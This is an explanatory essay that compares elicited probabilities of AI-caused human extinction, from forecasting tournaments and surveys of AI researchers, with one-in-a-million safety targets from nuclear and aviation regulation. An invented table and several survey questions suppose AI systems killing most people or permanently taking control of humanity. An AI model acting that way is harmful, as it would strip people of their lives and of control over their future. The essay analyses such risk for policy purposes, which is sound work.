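# Elicited Probabilities of AI Extinction Compared with One-in-a-Million Safety Targets

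## What an elicited extinction probability is and what a safety target is

Elicitation means asking people for a probability under a set procedure, then recording and combining their answers. Researchers have used it to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction. A safety target is a stated upper limit on how often a defined accident may happen. The limits for the worst accidents in nuclear power and aviation are very low, and some people propose limits as low or lower for extinction caused by AI.

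In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops and tests forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within months or a few years. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, according to the summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the Institute. A limit of one in a million per year allows about 0.008% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The superforecasters' figure is about fifty times that limit, and the experts' is nearly four hundred times. For scale, 3% is roughly the chance of tossing five heads in a row, 0.38% the chance of eight, and 0.008% the chance of thirteen or fourteen.

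Whether those ratios show a missed target depends on what the numbers measure, and a forecaster's 0.38% is a different kind of quantity from an engineer's limit.

### A probability with no frequency behind it

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, correctly labels the forecasts as subjective probabilities. A subjective probability is a person's degree of confidence that something will happen, so each person with an opinion on AI extinction has their own.

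Philosophers have long tried to define such a degree of confidence in terms of bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* analyses your degree of belief in an event as the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who says 3% for AI extinction should therefore consider £3 a fair price for a bet that pays £100 on extinction. But the winner of such a bet could not use the money. The same problem applied to a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* add that a betting price measures the chance that the event happens *and* somebody pays out, which for some events is much lower than the chance of the event alone. The usual solution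 is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not anyone bets. This preserves the definition, but the elicited number is then a report of a judgement, with no money at stake on the event itself.

Such reports can still be wrong in a way that others can detect. Suppose someone gives extinction by 2050 a probability of 1% and extinction by 2100 only 0.5%. A bettor can sell them a ticket that pays £100 if extinction happens by 2050 for £1, and buy from them a matching ticket for 2100 for 50p. The bettor comes out ahead whatever happens, because the 2100 ticket pays in every case in which the 2050 ticket does. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and the standard argument is that rational degrees of belief must not allow one. But this test only catches answers that contradict each other, so a person who says one in a billion throughout and a person who says 20% throughout can both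 pass.

Most forecasts can be checked against how often the predicted events happen. If it rains on about a tenth of the days for which a forecaster announced 10%, the forecaster is doing well. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction has not happened, can happen only once, and would leave nobody to score them. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Forecasts of very rare events run into a practical version of it. In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, a research director at the Institute, explained that if people are asked about many events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance, most likely none will occur, so the person who said 1% and the person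 who said one in a million will have the same record of non-events.

Natural extinction comes closest to being an exception. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, base their estimate on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, the chance of surviving that long would be below one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance of survival would still be only about 10%, so the rate is probably lower than that too. Using the longer record of the whole genus *Homo* lowers the likely bound to one in 870,000 a year, but even that record is slightly too short to establish a limit of one in a million by observation alone. Geology also provides evidence. *Extinction of the human species*,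 a 2025 review, puts floods of lava on the scale that accompanied past mass extinctions at one every 20 to 30 million years. Advanced AI has no comparable record, and we can't infer how dangerous it is from the survival of people who lived without it.

Asking experts for probabilities is accepted practice where data are scarce. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* allows assessors to work from the frequency of similar past outcomes where reliable data exist, and tells them to use expert judgement otherwise. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question, suitable experts, a review of the evidence, some protection against psychological biases and a record of the experts' reasons. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a study of ice sheets and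 sea level, defends expert probabilities by pointing out that nuclear safety analysts have worked with them for decades. For AI extinction, though, there are no data at all, so the estimate depends entirely on judgement.

### Median and mean

A panel gives a range of answers, which someone has to summarize. Suppose five people answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 1% and 5%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.4%. The mean, the sum of the answers divided by five, is 1.3%. If the fifth person changes their answer from 5% to 50%, the median stays at 0.4% but the mean rises to 10.3%.

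The Institute reports medians, so one extreme answer can't determine the headline figure. But the median would be 0.4% whether the most worried member said 5% or 50%. An auditor who thought each of the five members equally likely to have the right number would have to use the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 50% contributes ten percentage points by itself.

When the target is very low, the choice between median and mean matters a great deal. For five answers to have a median of 0.008%, three people must say 0.008% or less, and the other two can say anything. For the mean to be 0.008%, no one can say more than 0.04%. One answer of 1% would raise the mean to at least 0.2%, even if the other four people said zero. A report that "the experts" put the risk at some figure is therefore incomplete unless it names the statistic, and speakers are often imprecise about this. Karger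 described the experts' 6% for extinction from all causes as averaged across the experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the same 6% as the median.

### Three outcomes that one person can rate differently

The XPT defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of living humans within five years. A third outcome is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in large numbers, but lose control over their future for good. Many writers use "existential catastrophe" for some combination of these outcomes. The philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the term has no uniform meaning. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so his 10% estimate for AI over roughly a century,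 among the most familiar numbers in the field, covers more than extinction.

A respondent can give three quite different answers without any inconsistency. Take someone who divides the possibilities up to 2100 like this (the numbers are invented):

| What happens by 2100 | Probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill all but a few hundred people within months | 1% | extinction, catastrophe |
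| AI systems take control for good after a war that kills a third of humanity | 1% | catastrophe, disempowerment |
| AI systems take control for good and few people die | 3% | disempowerment |
| Automated weapons escalate a war that kills 15%, and humans stay in charge | 4% | catastrophe |
| None of these | 91% | none |

This person says 1% when asked about extinction, 4% when asked about permanent disempowerment, and 6% when asked about catastrophe. They may well say 9% if asked whether AI will do something terrible. A journalist could print any of the four as this person's estimate of "AI risk".

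Real forecasters' answers vary in much the same way. The superforecasters' median probability for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was more than five times their median for extinction. Some participants gave a reason to doubt extinction specifically: millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would have little incentive to make the effort to kill them. Karger said that the Institute's researchers found definitions in earlier writing on AI risk that ranged from people finding AI annoying to extinction, and that they wrote three pages specifying what their own question meant.

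An extinction probability also depends on the cause and the date specified. At one point in the same interview, Karger gave 6% and 1% as the two groups' figures for extinction by AI, but those are their figures for extinction from any cause. Elsewhere in the interview he gave the correct figures, 3% and 0.38%. If the person who directed the research can make this mistake, third-hand reports of the numbers may contain it too. Widening both the outcome and the period can also change an answer greatly. In a later project, the Institute brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were not. The sceptics put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.1%. They gave a probability of 30% that any of a cluster of bad outcomes would occur within 1,000 years, including the loss of half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing.

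### A limit per unit of exposure

A safety target is a limit on how often a particular event, such as a large release of radiation, may happen for a given amount of exposure, such as a year of running one plant or an hour of flight. Without the exposure, the number means very little. If every plant just meets a limit of one large release per million years, a country with 400 plants should expect one every 2,500 years, and a country with 4,000 plants should expect one every 250 years.

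The natural unit for extinction risk is a year of the whole world, since there is only one humanity. Forecasters in the XPT estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, regardless of who built it, whereas a company is responsible for its own systems. If ten companies each run a risk of exactly one in a million per year, the world bears a risk of about ten in a million per year, even though no company has exceeded its own limit. An elicited probability for AI as a whole can suggest that the total risk is too high, but it cannot by itself show which developer has exceeded its limit.

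A target also differs from a forecast in that it sets how much risk to tolerate rather than estimating how much to expect. A regulator deciding whether to license a system might use an elicited probability as evidence that the activity exceeds the limit. An auditor would want to know whether the probability and the target cover the same event and exposure. A developer arguing that its system is safe enough has an interest in citing the lowest respectable figure, and could find one in the XPT. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, well below the roughly 0.0008% that a one-in-a-million yearly limit allows over those eight years. But their median for 2100 is about fifty times what the same yearly limit allows by then.

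Whether a policymaker trusts superforecasters or experts matters more for some targets than for others. Karger's example was a policy that aims to bring the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%. Superforecasters put that risk at about 2% and experts at 12%, so whether it is already below 5% depends on which group the policymaker trusts. For a cap of 0.008% on extinction by 2100, the choice makes no difference because both groups' medians are above the cap. However, the medians don't settle whether the real risk is above it. Karger also warned that the truth need not lie between the two groups' estimates, and that people may be poor at telling one in a million from one in a billion or from 1%. If they are, the real risk could be lower than either median.

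Someone judging an estimate against a target should choose the target first, so that the estimates don't influence the choice. They should then check who answered each elicitation, what outcome and date it asked about, and whether the headline figure is a median or a mean. After converting the estimates and the target to the same unit, they should check whether the question could have produced an answer as low as the target, and find out why the groups who answered it did not reach agreement. They can then decide how much weight to give the result.

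## Choosing a target from nuclear power, aviation and proposals for AI

For the first two decades of civilian nuclear power, American regulators licensed reactors without any figure for how often one might melt down. Nobody had a method for calculating it until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Regulators made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents, required several layers of protection (defence in depth), and judged whether a plant was safe enough. Numerical limits came later. A 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, shows that most of them have weaker legal standing than people who quote them tend to assume.

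### What the nuclear figures limit

The best-known figure is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. It is a benchmark for the frequency of core damage, in which a reactor loses its cooling and the fuel overheats enough to break up or melt. The Commission adopted it in 1983 as a trial objective, left it out of the final policy of 1986, and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". In 1990 the Commission also ruled that risk calculations were still too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards. The figure has never been a condition of a licence, so an owner whose plant exceeds it is not breaking the law, but the staff expect that any changes the owner proposes will not raise the plant's calculated frequency.

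People often quote a core damage target of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for new designs. That figure came from the industry, and the utilities' research institute called it an "investment protection goal" because a melted core ruins the plant even if no one outside is hurt. The Commission praised the goal but declined to make it a requirement.

A melted core does little harm to people nearby while the containment building holds, so the Commission's staff also have a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for large early releases. "Early" means that the radiation escapes before people nearby can evacuate. The 1986 policy contained a stricter guideline of one in a million per reactor-year for any "large release", but it did not define the term. The staff spent years trying to define it and gave up in 1993, after finding that such a low frequency would make the guideline several orders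 of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve, whatever definition they chose.

The Commission did adopt those health objectives as numerical goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A similar objective covers fatal cancers within ten miles. A method the NRC has endorsed for advanced reactors converts these objectives into risks of about one in two million per plant-year for prompt death and one in 500,000 for cancer.

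The Commission also decided to compare mean estimates with its goals, as the auditor with five equally credible experts would. Anyone who applies a nuclear limit to AI should also use mean estimates, even though the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians.

### One in a million and one in a billion elsewhere

Guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a particular person's risk of dying from a hazard as broadly acceptable if it is below roughly one in a million per year. This figure is a guideline, but the law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so a company that meets the guideline may still have to do more.

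Aviation's one-in-a-billion target applies to failures of an aircraft's systems. Binding certification rules for large aeroplanes require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". In the accompanying guidance, American and European regulators interpret that phrase as about one in a billion per flight hour for each type of failure. The figure comes from taking a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributing a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, and dividing the result among an assumed hundred types of catastrophic failure.

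The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each hour of flight and the one-in-a-million target to each year, so the two can't be compared directly. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the limit has about a three-in-a-million chance per year of suffering any given one of these failures. Its chance of suffering at least one of the hundred is about 3 in 10,000 per year, which is higher than the American benchmark for core damage.

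| Figure | Event | Unit | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Core damage | Reactor-year | NRC benchmark, not a licensing standard |
| 1 in 100,000 | Core damage in new designs | Reactor-year | Industry goal that the NRC declined to require |
| 1 in 100,000 | Large early release | Reactor-year | NRC guideline for judging changes to a plant |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Large release, size never settled | Reactor-year | Guideline in the NRC's 1986 policy |
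| 1 in 2,000,000 | Prompt death of an average person within a mile | Plant-year | Numerical form of an NRC health objective |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Death of one person from a hazard | Year | British guideline for a broadly acceptable risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | One type of catastrophic aircraft failure | Flight hour | Guidance on a binding rule |

Even within American nuclear regulation, "one in a million per reactor-year" has referred to several kinds of accident. In 1973 regulatory staff suggested it for any accident that would give someone a radiation dose above the limits used in choosing reactor sites. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which gives the Commission expert advice, proposed it for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. In 1986 the Commission applied it to a "large release" of radioactive material, a term it left undefined. Someone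 who says that AI should meet "the one-in-a-million standard" therefore still has to say which event they mean and over what exposure.

### Practical elimination

International standards ask designers to "practically eliminate" nuclear accidents that would cause a large or early release of radioactive material, and a low calculated frequency is not enough to meet this requirement. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts an accident as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if designers can show with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely. Some boiling-water reactors, for example, have containments filled with nitrogen, so if overheating fuel gives off hydrogen, there is too little oxygen for it to explode. This argument depends on chemistry, so designers don't have to estimate how often sparks occur.

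American regulators also mix the two kinds of argument. To evaluate one class of advanced reactor, the Commission approved a goal that the containment should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents. It complements a numerical goal for how often the containment may fail. An NRC framework for future plants combines design rules with calculated probabilities, and uses defence in depth to cover what the calculations may have missed.

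An equivalent case for AI would have to explain why a system could not cause extinction even if it tried, perhaps because it lacked some necessary ability or access. A panel's low probability might rest on such an explanation or only on a feeling that extinction is far-fetched.

### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a limit for extinction by comparison with nuclear power. The journalist Damian Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, an interview from late 2025, quotes him making the argument in two sentences, next to estimates of catastrophic harm from company leaders. With the estimates included, it goes like this:

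1. People accept a nuclear meltdown rate of one in ten million per year.
2. Extinction is much worse than a meltdown, so the acceptable chance of extinction must be lower, somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion.
3. Leaders of AI companies put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%.
4. AI systems are therefore "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

The first step does not match the American figures. If "meltdown" means core damage, one in ten million is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark and a hundred times stricter than the industry's goal for new designs. It is also ten times stricter than the guideline for a large release. Russell has also used a different figure. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, the columnist Tanit Koch reports him as saying that we accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown. That is closer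 to the regulators' numbers, although it fits the guideline for a large release much better than the benchmark for core damage.

Despite this tenfold difference in the premise, Koch and PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* both give Russell's acceptable extinction risk as one in 100 million, and the latter quotes testimony in which he adds "per year". The acceptable risk of extinction is 10 to 100 times lower than that of a meltdown in one version and exactly 100 times lower in the other. Russell offers no rule for choosing this factor, and he seems more confident of the final number than of how he reaches it. Applying his factor of 10 to 100 to the Commission's actual benchmark for core damage gives an extinction limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year.

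The last step compares Russell's yearly limit with the company leaders' single probability for the whole event. Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives ten million, which is much larger than the ratio he states. His ratio would be right if the risk from AI were 0.1% per year, which is roughly 10% spread over a century. He may have made that conversion, but Whitworth doesn't quote him doing so. The leaders' figures also cover outcomes short of extinction. Koch's version requires the developer to show that the risk of *losing control* is below the threshold, and people could lose control of AI and survive.

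Even with these corrections, the loosest limit that Russell's reasoning supports, 1 in 100,000 per year, is a hundred times lower than 0.1%. But they do undermine the claim that nuclear regulators have already accepted a standard from which one in 100 million follows. That number is Russell's own judgement about what people would tolerate.

### Scaling the limit to the number of deaths

Russell's factor of 10 to 100 looks small compared with the difference in deaths. In 1976 the advisory committee proposed a limit of one in a million per year for an airliner-sized accident. Suppose such an accident kills a hundred people. Extinction would kill about eight billion, or 80 million times as many. If the acceptable frequency falls in proportion to the deaths, the limit for extinction is about one in 80 trillion per year.

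Some people would set an even lower target, because they regard one accident that kills a thousand people as worse than a thousand accidents that kill one person each. The committee included a mild version of this view in its 1980 trial goals by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. A single accident with 1,000 early deaths then counts as about 4,000 deaths. Eight billion deaths would count as nearly 100 times eight billion, not including the people who would never be born.

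The proportional rule's answer, one in 80 trillion, is easy to calculate but seems to have little practical use. It is nearly ten orders of magnitude below the same committee's goal of 1 in 10,000 for large-scale fuel melt. The committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate with great confidence a frequency much below that goal, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures, so it also proposed a separate limit on large releases after a melt. The rule is useful mainly for showing that one in 100 million per year is not an extreme demand. With eight billion people alive, that target still allows an average of 80 deaths a year, and one in a million allows 8,000.

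### Weighing the risk against the benefits

Economists would weigh the risk against the benefits. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner deciding for humanity whether to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In the good case, the economy grows 20% to 30% a year, roughly the historical growth rate of computing power. In the bad cases, humans die out, either at once or later. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might give up the technology if the risk could not be eliminated.

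This result depends on whether there is a limit to the well-being that wealth can provide. Suppose life today already provides 95% of the maximum (an invented figure). A planner with a single chance to build AI should then accept an extinction risk of up to 5%, because a 95% chance of the maximum is worth the same as keeping what we have. If well-being can rise without limit, a large enough economic boom can justify a much higher risk, and Growiec and Prettner's main result can be overturned.

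A limit based on benefits can be thousands of times looser than one in a million, and it depends heavily on an assumption about well-being that is very hard to test. The planner in my example also faces an unrealistic choice between building AI now and never building it. If waiting ten years would make the technology safer, the planner should count only the benefits of having AI ten years earlier.

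The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also considers alternatives, and one of its goals is that the risks of nuclear power should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity. Its advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours. Taking that into account, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from nuclear power for the same output. Russell believes that a safe form of superintelligent AI is possible, though difficult. If he is right, the current approach should be compared with that alternative.

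### Whether to set a number, and who should set it

There is also a case for having no numerical limit. Nobody has observed an AI system causing extinction, and there is no agreed model of how it would happen, so people may wrongly assume that a numerical limit can be checked. Nuclear regulators were in a similar position before 1975, and they relied on design rules. Russell himself sometimes argues this way, comparing advanced AI to an aeroplane that the whole world boards and that never lands. He says we should refuse to board unless we are "absolutely sure" that everyone has done their job.

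The objection is a good reason not to treat a limit as a pass mark, but a weaker reason to have no limit at all. In 1979 the advisory committee acknowledged that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, and still recommended numerical goals as yardsticks for that judgement. Without a numerical limit, a developer who considers a 1% risk acceptable and a critic who considers it outrageous may never discover that they disagree about how much risk is tolerable rather than about the facts.

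Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object instead to who is choosing the target. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic institutions, and that AI in defence and critical infrastructure should meet the thresholds already established for other dangerous systems. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends once the risk has been quantified. Starr also suggested an upper bound of one death per 10,000 people per year and a far lower design target. The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote gives this target both as 10⁻⁸ and as 0.1 deaths per million, which is 10⁻⁷, ten times higher.

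Russell takes a similar position on who should decide. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

### Numerical limits proposed for AI

Existing AI laws and company policies contain parts of such a limit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. These definitions specify the size of an accident but not how often one may happen. Company policies mostly specify what a model can do. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional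 expected harm at severe scale" without quantifying it.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to convert this language into comparable quantities. For each way of misusing a model, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success causes, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. In another invented example, if AI raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 2,000, and each attempt had a 1% chance of causing $2 million of damage, the additional expected harm would be $20 million a year. They apply a further multiplier for how the developer releases the model, since anyone can copy an openly published model and remove its safeguards.

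The method works best for cyberattacks, where there are rough estimates of total damage, though Anterola and colleagues describe their own inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too weak for any numerical floor. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a threshold based on how fast AI is improving instead of on expected harm. Extinction caused by AI is harder to estimate than any of these, and they don't propose a limit for it. Russell's figure is the only one discussed here that addresses extinction directly, and no regulator has adopted it.

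### Two reference limits

Limits of one in a million per year and one in 100 million per year cover a useful part of this disagreement. Both apply to the total yearly probability, across all developers worldwide, that AI causes human extinction.

One in a million is the more lenient target. If extinction has that probability each year, each person has the same chance of dying from it, and that risk would be broadly acceptable for an individual under the British guideline. It is also about twice the risk of prompt death that the American objective allows for a nuclear plant's closest neighbours. Russell's reasoning gives the same number if it starts from the core damage benchmark and uses his larger factor. Someone who thinks it matters that everyone would die together, or who cares about future generations, has good reason to want a lower limit.

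One in 100 million is the less strict end of Russell's range and the number he has repeated most consistently. A planner who expects enormous benefits from AI may consider both this limit and one in a million too strict, while someone who scales the limit to the number of deaths will consider both far too loose. An annual extinction risk above one in a million exceeds both limits, and a risk between the two meets only the one-in-a-million limit.

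## Reading the surveys of AI researchers

In January 2024 newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that surveyed the field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It is 500 times what a limit of one in a million per year allows over a century, but this does not settle the comparison, because AI Impacts gave most of its respondents no deadline and its questions did not separate extinction from other terrible outcomes.

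### The people invited and the questions they get

AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who published in the previous year at certain leading venues. The venues were two machine-learning conferences until 2022, and have been five conferences and a journal since 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers that year, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those it contacted.

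Each respondent gets one of three extinction questions at random. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they don't all name the same cause, and only one sets a deadline. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers from 2023:

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
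|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" | Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean answer to the first version of the question was 16.2%, three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The mean is the figure to compare with a nuclear-style limit. Kestin and Soares, who later put an adapted form of the question to an audience at Harvard, report it in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

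The second version has the highest median, even though it asks about only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Losing control of AI can't be more likely than all of those ways together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more respondents choose the higher figure. Here the share giving at least 10% differs by only four percentage points, which could be chance.

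For a fourth question, all respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. This category is at least as broad as the one in the other questions, and respondents had to assume that the technology arrives, so one would expect a mean higher than 16.2%. Having to divide the 100% among good outcomes as well may have lowered it. Another team's 2019 survey of authors from two of these conferences asked nearly the same question and found a median of 2%.

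### What the 5% covers

Only the 655 people who answered the third version gave probabilities that can be compared directly with a yearly limit. An undated 5% would be compatible with one in a million per year if the respondent had roughly the next 50,000 years in mind. Few people probably did, but the question allows it. AI Impacts points out that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time. The reverse doesn't follow, so the larger group's undated answers can't be used in place of dated ones.

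All three versions also combine extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts included both to cover any scenario that amounts to the end of humanity. It says it can't tell how much of the 5% is literal extinction, though some evidence suggests the share is low. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and AI researchers often seem more worried about other things.

The 5% estimate for a fixed period would meet the one-in-a-million limit only if the median respondent thought extinction accounted for at most 1/500 of that probability. To meet a limit of one in 100 million, the share could be at most 1/50,000. Someone could believe this, but a developer who cites the ambiguity as a defence should have to argue for a share that small.

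### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts published the results of its fourth survey in September 2026, and the extinction answers are available from press reports. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the undated question about AI advances, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions, 1,489 people gave a mean of 18.2%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, also gives a mean of 18% and a median of 10%.

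Researchers' median estimate doubled in just over a year, but opinion changed much less than that. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2024, compared with about 47% in 2023 when the answers are combined in the same way. The median doubled because this small rise took the share of respondents giving at least 10% past half. The mean on the undated question rose by only about two percentage points.

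The answers still vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reads the 25th percentile off the survey's chart as 1% and the 75th as 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. But even 1% is far above 0.01%, the most that a one-in-a-million yearly limit allows over a century, so most respondents agree that the risk exceeds that limit.

The data were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. They probably also underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

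### Whether the question suggests the answer

Several researchers blame the survey's alarming answers on its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objects that some require respondents to assume machines will outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions call for speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

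Dietterich's objection applies to the question that asks respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, and that question produced the lowest mean. The three extinction questions don't assume that such machines will exist, so a respondent who thinks them impossible can answer zero. Van Erven's complaint is harder to dismiss, because respondents had no agreed model of extinction to work through. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their numbers.

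A team at University College London instead let researchers name their own worries. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers on a popular preprint site, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They sorted 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories, with up to three per answer. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, while 4.0% concerned keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, and 1.0% concerned people losing their agency or sense of meaning to automation. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. In another question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

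O'Donovan and colleagues regard their 3% as a corrective to the attention given to extinction, and argue that asking for a probability hides how varied researchers' concerns are. But a person's greatest worry is very weak evidence of the probability they would give to something else. Suppose a homeowner thinks her house has a 1% chance of burning down in the next ten years, and knows that the roof leaks. Asked what worries her most about the house, she will probably say the roof. An insurer would be wrong to conclude that she considers a fire impossible. An insurer who surveyed the whole street and found that 3% of the owners mentioned fire would also be wrong to report a 3% risk of fire.

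The two surveys are compatible. AI Impacts asked its 2024 respondents how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% said AI making it easier to spread false information deserves substantial or extreme concern. Fewer than half said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Many of the people who gave at least a 10% probability of extinction or disempowerment must therefore consider other problems at least as pressing.

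The London survey suggests that many researchers don't think about extinction until someone asks, which affects how much weight their estimates deserve. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the median was also 5% among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. The survey described the lowest option as "I can't remember thinking about this." AI Impacts cites the result as evidence that enthusiasts didn't inflate the median, and it is good evidence of that. But if people who have hardly considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be what people say when they think something is unlikely but serious. People who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, so more thought did not lead them to a tiny number.

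### Who chooses to reply

Critics also suspect that worried researchers are more likely to fill in the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation, and that such surveys attract people with less email to answer or a strong wish to be heard. She also objected that AI Impacts did not invite authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that AI Impacts gets some of its funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard AI as a threat to human survival.

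AI Impacts replies that most people can't know the survey is about extinction when they decide whether to take part. The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part, but only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of machines smarter than humans. It also says that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, and that it spends much of the money on paying respondents to reduce bias.

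AI Impacts also compares its 15% response rate with 4% for the London survey, but the London team reports 7.6%. Both London figures are correct, because 7.6% of the people invited started the survey and about 4% were included in the analysis. The 7.6% is the fairer comparison, since AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who entered any answer. In its 2024 round, AI Impacts received replies from 10% and analysed 8%, so it no longer has much of an advantage. O'Donovan and colleagues also expect that their respondents are not perfectly representative of AI researchers.

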